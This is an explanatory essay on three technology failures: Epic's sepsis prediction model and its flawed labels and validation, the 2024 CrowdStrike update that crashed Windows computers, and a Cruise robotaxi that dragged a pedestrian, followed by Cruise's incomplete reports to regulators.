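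One of the most common programs of this kind is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the Wisconsin electronic health records company Epic Systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported in 2021 that 170 Epic customers, with hundreds of hospitals among them, used it. That year, University of Michigan researchers found that the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their own hospital, and that almost nine in ten of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Unlike an airbag, which acts by itself, an alert can help only if it tells clinicians something they don't already know while there is still time to use it.

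### From patient record to alert

The original model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each item it takes from the record by a weight, adds the results to get a sum z, and converts that sum into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 / (1 + e^−z)

If z is −3, the score is about 5. If a new laboratory result adds 0.5 to z, the score rises to about 8. The developers choose the weights that best fit past patients, with a penalty on large weights so that the score depends less on coincidences in the data.

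The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and that a committee at Michigan's hospital chose 6.

Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Its developers assumed that the patterns in those records would hold in hundreds of other hospitals. To train the model, they also had to label which past patients had sepsis and when it began. In Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says Epic identified cases from hospital billing codes and used the time a clinician intervened, for example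 by ordering antibiotics, as the marker of onset.

They also assumed that staff would not already suspect sepsis when an alert appeared, but the label undermined this assumption. If "onset" means the moment when a doctor acts, software can do well in training by finding signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The model's inputs included one such sign, antibiotics.

### What the Michigan researchers found

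Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at Michigan's hospitals. The hospitals had a licence for the model, which Epic described as highly accurate, but he found no independent test of it. When the model fails to flag a patient, the case looks like ordinary sepsis that doctors were slow to notice, so only a count across many patients could reveal a problem.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles, Singh and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on patients from outside the data used to build it. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnostic code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours.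 By these criteria, 2,552 patients had sepsis.

At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases flagged | 843 / 2,552 | 33% |
| Specificity | Share of other stays not flagged | 29,775 / 35,903 | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged stays with sepsis | 843 / 6,971 | 12% |
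| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged stays without sepsis | 29,775 / 31,484 | 95% |
| Alert burden | Flagged stays per case caught | 6,971 / 843 | 8.3 |

The 95% in the table sounds good, but 93% of all stays were free of sepsis anyway.

The researchers also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. Epic claimed at least 0.76 in its information sheet, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. Part of the gap arose because they defined sepsis differently from Epic. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but considered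 billing codes too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

The alert burden depends heavily on how staff use the scores. If they reassessed a patient every time the score exceeded 6, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours. If each patient triggered only one alert, the figure would be 15, according to Healthcare Innovation. That is more than the eight in the table, presumably because the researchers applied a stricter test of which alerts came in time.

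So many alerts create a risk of alert fatigue, in which staff who see many false alerts begin to ignore all alerts. Wong and colleagues inferred this risk from the number of alerts and did not observe how staff responded. Kamran and colleagues mention that false alerts can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics and draw attention away from patients who have sepsis.

The alert was meant to catch sepsis that doctors overlooked, but it was about half as likely to flag patients they treated late as those they treated promptly. Treatment counted as prompt if the patient received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 patients the model caught, 183 were not treated promptly. Of the 1,709 it missed, about 60% were treated promptly and roughly 684 were not. The model therefore flagged 183 of about 867 patients treated late, or 21%, compared with about 39% of those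 treated promptly.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a later study found the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. TechTarget reports that a review of 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools, published up to August 2025, found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

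### Scores that reflected doctors' suspicions

Kamran and colleagues then tested whether the scores followed doctors' suspicions. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each case they noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) or a lactate test (which can show that organs lack oxygen). In 85% of cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers recalculated the model's accuracy repeatedly, each time using only scores from before an earlier cutoff.

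| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figures in the top row don't measure how well the alert predicts sepsis, because they include scores from after the illness had developed. The bottom row covers the period before anyone has begun to act, when an alert could help most. At that stage, 5% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% of all patients who did, so an alert gave staff practically no information.

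Researchers call this problem label leakage, which occurs when information about the answer gets into the inputs. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that such data can make a model look very accurate but may enter the record too late to speed up treatment.

Leakage probably accounts for only part of the decline. Early prediction is harder for any model because the patient's record contains less information. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so more than half of the Epic model's loss might have occurred without leakage. The cause made little practical difference, since neither model could identify patients before doctors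 did.

### Epic's reply and the question of deaths

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's statement that the threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said a higher threshold would be right for ward doctors and nurses, and that each health system had to balance missed cases against false alarms for its own users.

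The choice of threshold does not explain the model's poor performance, although different users do need different thresholds. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range Epic had suggested, and a higher one could only have added to the two-thirds of cases already missed. Changing the threshold also would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That benefit could be real, and an average accuracy figure would not show it. But staff would have had to assess 6,971 patients to find those 183, or 38 for each one found.

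Epic's better argument was about patient outcomes. When Kamran and colleagues published their results, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and reported benefits to patients. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an alert saves lives, because an inaccurate alert might still help by making nurses check more people, and doctors might have already started treatment by the time an accurate one appears. In the defibrillator trials, researchers settled a similar question by counting deaths instead of correct shocks.

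But the evidence on deaths is weak. Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the model improves outcomes. Cull and colleagues, who conducted that study, compared periods before and after a hospital introduced the alert and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterwards.

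Dutta and colleagues object that Cull and colleagues found their cases through billing codes, and that staff who pay more attention to sepsis also record milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases and 20 deaths in one year. The next year it has the same patients but also labels 50 mild cases as sepsis, and two of those patients die. The death rate falls from 20% to about 15%, even though the alert saved no one. Kamran and colleagues also cite research in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics, which is the most obvious way it could save lives.

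### The revised model

A hospital dissatisfied with the alerts could raise the threshold, limit how often they appeared or switch them off. Because an alert takes no physical action, a hospital would lose unusually little by switching it off. By Michigan's figures, doing so would have given up a possible benefit to 183 patients and spared staff 6,128 false alerts in ten months. These measures changed only how the hospital used the scores, and Epic had to redesign the model to improve the scores themselves.

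Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version replaces the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also train it on their own patients' records, so it relies much less on data from the three health systems used to develop the first version.

Epic also changed the label, replacing billing codes with Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires a marked worsening of organ function and a suspected infection. Hospital computers count an infection as suspected if the patient had a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so the new label still depends on what clinicians do. If nobody suspects sepsis and the patient never receives antibiotics, the software learns from the case as an example of a patient without sepsis.

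The timing may also be wrong. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. People answering a survey about sepsis may suspect it sooner than a busy doctor would, but a warning two or three hours before Sepsis-3 onset could still come after good doctors would want to act.

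### Better accuracy, many false alerts

The revised model is clearly more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had trained it locally. To compare results across the systems, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of cases in each one.

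| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |

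On the same patients, the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The new model also lost little accuracy when the researchers excluded scores generated after clinicians had begun to act, which suggests that Epic had largely dealt with the leakage.

A hospital cannot copy another's alert threshold. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even with the right local threshold, most alerts are false because sepsis is rare. Staff would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within 12 hours.

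The results may overstate the model's accuracy for two reasons. First, its scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. Second, staff could see the alerts. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Recorded sepsis did not become more common after the change of model, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

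Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals by running the locally trained model without showing clinicians its scores. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition behind US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 for the CDC's surveillance definition. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but it flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of those involved sepsis.

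The silent test's results on leakage are also less reassuring than the paper's summary suggests. The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis. This holds for scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic, but for scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75. A related measure of precision improved at the same time, so the result is hard to interpret.

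An AUROC of 0.89 also cannot be compared directly with Michigan's original 0.63. More than two-thirds of the patients in the Mass General Brigham study went home from the emergency department, and a model can easily score people with minor complaints lower than people who are seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The comparison of both versions on the same patients is much better evidence of improvement.

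In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local training in 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, and found that the results depended greatly on the method of counting. When they used each patient's highest score, as most researchers do, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. This method counts the model as correct if the score was high at any time in the eight hours before sepsis, and leaves out earlier false alerts in the same patient. When they judged the scores hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Local training might have improved both results.

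Tuttle and colleagues also tested a common remedy for alert fatigue, which is to mute further alerts for eight hours after each one. Wong and colleagues had found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts, and recommended that hospitals use such a strategy. Tuttle and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. A patient who later develops sepsis often triggers a false alert soon after arrival, and the muting then hides the true one. Muting could be an over-correction, though one preprint is not enough to settle the matter. A hospital that mutes alerts should at least count how many true ones it loses.

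Wong and colleagues consider the revised model generally less accurate than rivals such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, though they base this on published figures from different patients. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch in another organisation's emergency departments. Epic's first model had not had this kind of check when hospitals began to adopt it. The title of a study of another product, *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, refers to predicting deaths, which is different from preventing them.

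None of the three 2026 evaluations of Epic's revised model measured its effect on deaths. A trial measuring that effect would have to count deaths among all patients, not just those doctors labelled septic.

### Who should have found the error

Epic let each hospital choose its own threshold, and Wong and colleagues now advise hospitals to test the revised model on their own patients. Large academic systems can do that, but a small hospital has too few sepsis cases to measure the model's performance precisely. The small rural hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 Sepsis-3 cases among 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. If the model's true sensitivity were 60%, an estimate from 102 cases would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Someone would also have to extract and check the records.

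Letting each hospital set the alert threshold can also obscure who is responsible for the rest of the model. A hospital can decide how many false alerts its staff will tolerate, but it cannot correct a misleading label by moving the threshold. Epic chose the label, the inputs and the hospitals that supplied the training data. It was also in the best position to compare results across its customers, since each hospital could see only its own. Epic should therefore have looked for errors common to all hospitals, while each hospital should have checked for differences in its own patients and in how its staff responded.

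Secrecy made the alert harder to evaluate. The Michigan researchers complained in 2021 that vendors' reports on their own models were confidential and had not been peer-reviewed. Epic replied that its customers had "complete transparency", but outside researchers still could not check its claims. Wong and colleagues wanted the professional bodies that write treatment guidelines to make formal recommendations about such software, so that each hospital would not have to judge it alone.

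Many hospitals have also been slow to adopt the correction. By August 2025, almost three years after Epic released the revised model, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

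## The CrowdStrike update that disabled the computers it protected

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, could send a change to millions of computers within minutes, whereas many hospitals took years to replace Epic's first sepsis model. On 19 July 2024, one such change crashed an estimated 8.5 million computers running Falcon, CrowdStrike's program for detecting and stopping attacks. The company withdrew the change after 78 minutes, but by then the crashed computers could no longer receive a correction.

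### Why security software ran in the kernel

Endpoint security software runs on each of an organisation's computers (its "endpoints") and looks for behaviour that suggests an attack, such as an unknown program encrypting many files. It can then alert staff or stop the program.

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware. If an ordinary program fails, Windows can close it and keep running, but a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

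Security companies had good reasons to accept that risk. *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (2024), by Sophos, a CrowdStrike competitor, explains that kernel access lets security software see activity almost as it happens and block harmful actions before they take effect. Kernel access also helps the software keep working when attackers have compromised part of Windows. Falcon's kernel driver loads early in startup to catch malware that runs before ordinary programs do.

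### Data that seemed safer than code

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. The first was a sensor release, which contained new program code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company tested each release, ran it on its own computers and then gave it to early adopters before offering it to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

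A content update contained only data describing patterns of behaviour for the existing program to look for, so CrowdStrike could respond to new methods of attack without changing any code. After a program called the Content Validator checked each update, CrowdStrike sent it to all customers at once. Customers who delayed sensor releases could not delay content updates in the same way.

This arrangement made sense only if a data file was much less dangerous than new code. In its review, CrowdStrike correctly stresses that content "is not code or a kernel driver", but the kernel driver acted on the content, so a new file could make old code do something it had never done before. Microsoft's certification didn't address this risk either, because its tests covered each sensor release with the content files that existed at the time, but not the files that CrowdStrike sent out later.

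### A rule for a value that did not exist

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could watch for misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Staff could write detection rules with 21 fields, each compared with a value from the computer. But as CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch stayed hidden because a rule can contain a wildcard, which accepts anything in a field. Every rule in the 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in field 21, and so did the first four rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers. The software therefore never needed the missing value. On 19 July the company prepared two more rules, one of which required something specific in field 21. The failure then unfolded in five steps:

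1. The Content Validator compared the rule with a definition that listed 21 fields, and passed it.
2. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent the rules to customers' computers, which saved them to disk.
3. The next time Windows notified Falcon of named-pipe activity, the driver looked for the 21st value in a list of 20.
4. It read the memory just beyond the end of the list and treated what it found there as the address of some text. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed.
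5. The computer restarted, the driver loaded the same file, and Windows crashed again.

Falcon had not mistaken anything for an attack. It crashed while examining ordinary activity, before it could decide whether to act.

CrowdStrike wrote in its review that it released the rules because of the tests in March, its trust in the validator and the success of the earlier rules. Those earlier rules had run for months on a very large number of computers, but none of them had used field 21. Estimates of the risk of rare harms usually assume that future events will resemble past ones, and no amount of experience with wildcards could show what a specific value would do.

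Running the new rules on a single Windows computer would probably have revealed the fault. The Stack, a technology news site, criticised CrowdStrike for relying on the validator instead of testing how content updates behaved on real machines.

### Why withdrawal did not repair the computers

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27 UTC, so computers that had been switched off or disconnected until then never received it. But many of the affected machines crashed every time they started, before they could connect to the internet and download a replacement.

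The repair was simple. GeekWire reported that someone had to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* noted that staff had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it. Any product that receives remote updates, including a driverless car, needs a way to recover that still works when its main software does not.

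CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97% of its level in the week before the update by 24 July, and to about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days. These percentages include computers that never crashed, which makes the repair look faster than it was. If half of all the sensors had gone down, 3% still missing would mean that 6% of the crashed machines were waiting for repair.

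### The effect on hospitals

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was disproportionately large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the outage also affected banks, factories, ports and emergency services.

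*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of the outage's effect on hospitals. The researchers were already scanning hospital networks for signs of ransomware. Every few hours, they checked whether internet-facing systems responded at 2,232 US hospitals that use Epic's records software. They tested both general network addresses and the connections that hospitals provide for exchanging patient records.

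On 19 July, researchers detected disruption at 759 hospitals, 34% of those they examined. They classified 239 of the 1,098 services that stopped responding as directly relevant to patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. More than half of the services were irrelevant to patient care or could not be identified. Connections to health records were down for a median of 5.1 hours, but 43 hospitals had network outages of more than two days.

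CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". In its statement, printed in *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals* (Becker's Hospital Review), the company objected that the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or Falcon and had not confirmed the outages with the hospitals. It also said they had ignored an unrelated failure of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, at about the same time.

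These objections make it uncertain which outages CrowdStrike caused, but failures rose sharply that day. The record connections failed 128 times on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 times a day in the two weeks before the update and 10.5 in the two weeks after it. An Azure failure could explain part of the increase, though the researchers' method was poor at detecting problems in cloud services.

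The count of 759 is less reliable. Scans of network addresses identified most of those hospitals, flagging a hospital when its number of responses differed from the usual level by two standard deviations or more. Some hospitals will cross that threshold on an ordinary day, and the paper doesn't report how many normally do.

Tully and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm outages with clinicians, and that a system that stopped responding from outside might still have worked inside the hospital. They also did not measure whether patients were harmed.

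### Corrections to the code and the tests

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published on 6 August 2024, lists a correction for each weakness that had let the fault through.

| Weakness | Correction | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The code supplied 20 values for 21 fields | Supply all 21, and compare the two numbers whenever engineers build the sensor | Build check from 27 July; corrected sensors due by 9 August |
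| The sensor could read past the end of the list | Check the list's length before reading it | Written on 25 July; due on existing sensors by 9 August |
| Tests used only a wildcard in field 21 | Test every field with a specific value | Complete by 6 August |
| The validator expected 21 values | Reject rules that use more fields than the code supplies | Due by 19 August |
| New rules did not each go through a test in the sensor | Test every rule before release | In place by 6 August |
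| All customers received content at once | Release in stages and let customers choose the timing | In place by 6 August, with finer control to follow |

The check on the list's length, called a bounds check, is the most useful correction to the code. If someone miscounts the fields again, the check should prevent the sensor from trying to read the missing value and crashing the computer. But the check is part of the sensor, so it protects only computers that have received the new version.

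To protect the others, CrowdStrike also changed the validator to accept only a wildcard in field 21. The validator runs on CrowdStrike's own systems, so the change covered every customer without any of them having to install anything.

### How a staged rollout limits the damage

Under the new procedure, a content update goes first to a small "canary" group. If it passes, CrowdStrike releases it to successively larger groups. After each release, the company waits for a period it calls bake-in time and collects data on crashes, false detections and performance. It then releases the update to the next group or withdraws it.

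The size of the groups and the length of the wait both matter. Suppose a company has 10 million computers and divides them into groups of 1,000, 100,000, 1 million and the rest. It releases an update that crashes every computer that installs it and, like CrowdStrike, needs 78 minutes to notice the problem and withdraw the update.

| Release plan | Computers that crash | Time before the last group gets a good update |
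|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 10,000,000 | None |
| 30 minutes between groups | 1,101,000 | 90 minutes |
| 2 hours between groups | 1,000 | 6 hours |

With 30-minute waits, the second group receives the update after 30 minutes and the third after 60, both before anyone withdraws it. Shrinking the first group to 100 computers would make almost no difference, because the third group accounts for most of the crashes. Faster detection would help much more. If the company could stop the rollout within 20 minutes, the 30-minute plan would also limit the damage to 1,000 computers. A computer stuck in a restart loop may be unable to report a crash, so the monitoring has to detect when computers stop communicating.

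A small first group will miss most rare faults. If an update crashes only one computer in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual combination of software, there is about a 90% chance that it will crash none of the computers in a group of 1,000. It would crash about ten in the group of 100,000, but those crashes could be hard to notice. If one computer in 1,000 crashes for unrelated reasons during the wait, the company would already expect about 100 crashes, give or take ten. The fault would stand out clearly only in the group of a million, where it would add about 100 crashes to the usual 1,000.

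A staged rollout can also miss a common fault if nothing triggers it during the rollout. CrowdStrike had released the faulty sensor code in stages in February 2024, and it caused no trouble for almost five months because no rule used field 21. Each new rule therefore needs its own staged release, even if the code that reads it was already released in stages.

Customers can now choose when and where they receive content updates. A hospital could take them immediately on office computers and later on machines that staff use to treat patients. The delay could help it avoid problems that other customers found first. But if every customer waited, CrowdStrike would learn little about an update beyond what it found on its own computers.

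### When waiting is dangerous

An update that blocks an attack already under way can protect a computer only once it arrives. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that a successful cyberattack on a hospital causes an average of more than 24 days of downtime and costs $10 million on average. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in the UK's National Health Service. The hospitals had to divert ambulances, cancel operations and delay cancer care, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*.

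The best waiting time therefore depends on what the update is for. Suppose that one content update in 10,000 would crash all 10 million computers if everyone received it at once. Sending every update to everyone at once would then cause an average of 1,000 crashes per update. Under the two-hour plan, most computers wait six hours for protection. If attackers take over 167 computers an hour that the update would have protected, they take over about 1,000 during the delay, and the two plans do equal harm, assuming a takeover is as damaging as a crash. If a takeover does ten times as much damage, the delay does more harm than it prevents once attackers take over more than about 17 computers an hour.

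These figures are invented, but they show why a company might want a faster schedule for emergencies, which could still include a brief canary release. The July fault occurred at the next notification of named-pipe activity, so running the update on a small group of computers for a few minutes would probably have exposed it. There was also no emergency that day. According to CrowdStrike's review, the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a delay of some hours would have done little harm.

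Customers who postpone updates face a similar trade-off with Windows itself. The Japanese technology site @IT (*Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意*, 2026) counted 1,093 vulnerabilities fixed in Microsoft's November 2026 updates, the third month in a row with roughly 1,000. Attackers were already exploiting one of them, in the Outlook email program. The November Windows update also repaired a fault that had stopped some USB audio devices from working since September. Anyone who had avoided the September update to keep a headset working had also missed two months of security fixes.

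### Microsoft's rules and the move out of the kernel

CrowdStrike could correct its own procedures, but other companies' security software also ran in the Windows kernel. In September 2024, Microsoft met security vendors and government officials to discuss how to prevent another such failure. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) sets out new requirements for vendors in the Microsoft Virus Initiative, who must release updates gradually through deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response plans. CrowdStrike said in June 2025 that it had met all the requirements, though an independent audit would be better evidence.

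Microsoft also built Quick Machine Recovery, which it says lets administrators send a targeted repair to a computer that cannot start, without physical access to the machine. This addresses the need for physical access that made the 2024 repair so slow. The tool works through the Windows Recovery Environment, a separate system that can run when Windows itself fails. But Microsoft planned to turn it on by default only in the Home edition of Windows 11. Administrators have to enable it on the Pro and Enterprise editions, which organisations like those hit in 2024 generally use.

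The larger change is to move security software out of the kernel. David Weston, the Microsoft executive in charge of Windows security, told CRN that customers and governments had asked for an alternative because kernel crashes have such serious consequences. Microsoft planned to give some vendors a private preview of the new system in July 2025. Microsoft's *What's next* announced the system's general release on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

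IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* describes how the new design works. Windows reports activity involving files, programs, system settings and other resources to security software that runs outside the kernel, like an ordinary program. The security software determines whether the activity is dangerous and, where the system supports it, can request that Windows block it. If the software fails, Windows should be able to contain the failure. Security software could still slow a computer down or block legitimate work. The design also makes many vendors depend on the same Microsoft component, so a fault in that component could affect all of their customers.

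Vendors will adopt the system gradually, and Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers. CrowdStrike plans to support the system in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027 while keeping its kernel protections. A fault in Falcon's driver could therefore still crash Windows, and staged rollout will remain an important protection for CrowdStrike's customers.

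## Robotaxis that moved when they should have stayed still

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a driver. Its operator usually owns the whole fleet and can install a correction in every car within weeks, whereas safer airbags took years to spread. Finding out whether the correction worked is harder than installing it. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, both programmed their cars to get out of the way in certain situations. A Cruise car did so with a woman trapped underneath it, and Waymo cars drove past school buses while children were getting on and off.

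### Stopping or pulling over

After a collision, Cruise's software could keep the car where it was or move it out of traffic. A car stopped in a lane may cause another crash. Cruise also had another reason to keep its cars from blocking streets, because San Francisco officials had complained about congestion and interference with emergency crews.

Engineers call the state that a pullover is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the term overstates how safe this state is. It means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the safest option available.

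According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), whether the car stopped immediately or pulled over after a collision depended on who or what it had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. A frontal collision with a pedestrian called for an emergency stop, while a side impact counted as less serious and could lead the car to pull over. The design assumed that the software would correctly detect where the person was.

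### How the car misread the impact

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane. An empty Cruise robotaxi then struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

Cruise (2024) later released a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel had written for its boards, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software used the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit to locate the impact. The woman was on the ground close to the bumper, where the car's body hid most of her from its laser sensors. The sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

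Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane, where Cruise's rules allowed it to stop. But its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software directed the car further over. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

A safeguard meant for mechanical and sensor faults stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and the wheels turned at different speeds. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and ordered a stop. Without that safeguard, the car could have continued its pullover for up to 100 feet. One camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person.

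The pullover was a false activation, since the car had no need to move, and it injured the woman. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The system worked as designed but used an incorrect location for the woman and an incorrect map.

Exponent's own figures suggest that the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, although Exponent concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even then. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough, so a car that braked at once would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent is more convincing about human drivers, who typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It also found that an attentive human would have noticed the impact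 and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, could have investigated. They could communicate with a car and advise it from a distance, although they did not supervise it continuously. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

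Koopman argues that the software had enough evidence of a collision with a pedestrian that it should have waited for approval before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same recommendation and adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise briefed officials later that day. They included some who met with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars.

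Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise meant to disclose the dragging by playing a 45-second video and letting it "speak for itself". A poor internet connection interrupted the video in both meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and asked about it.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, which is evidence against a plan to hide it. But Luu, who published detailed notes on the boards' report, points out that Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the pullover. The second was filed by a paralegal who had not been told to add it.

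Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead the regulators. This finding is limited because the lawyers worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also notes that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

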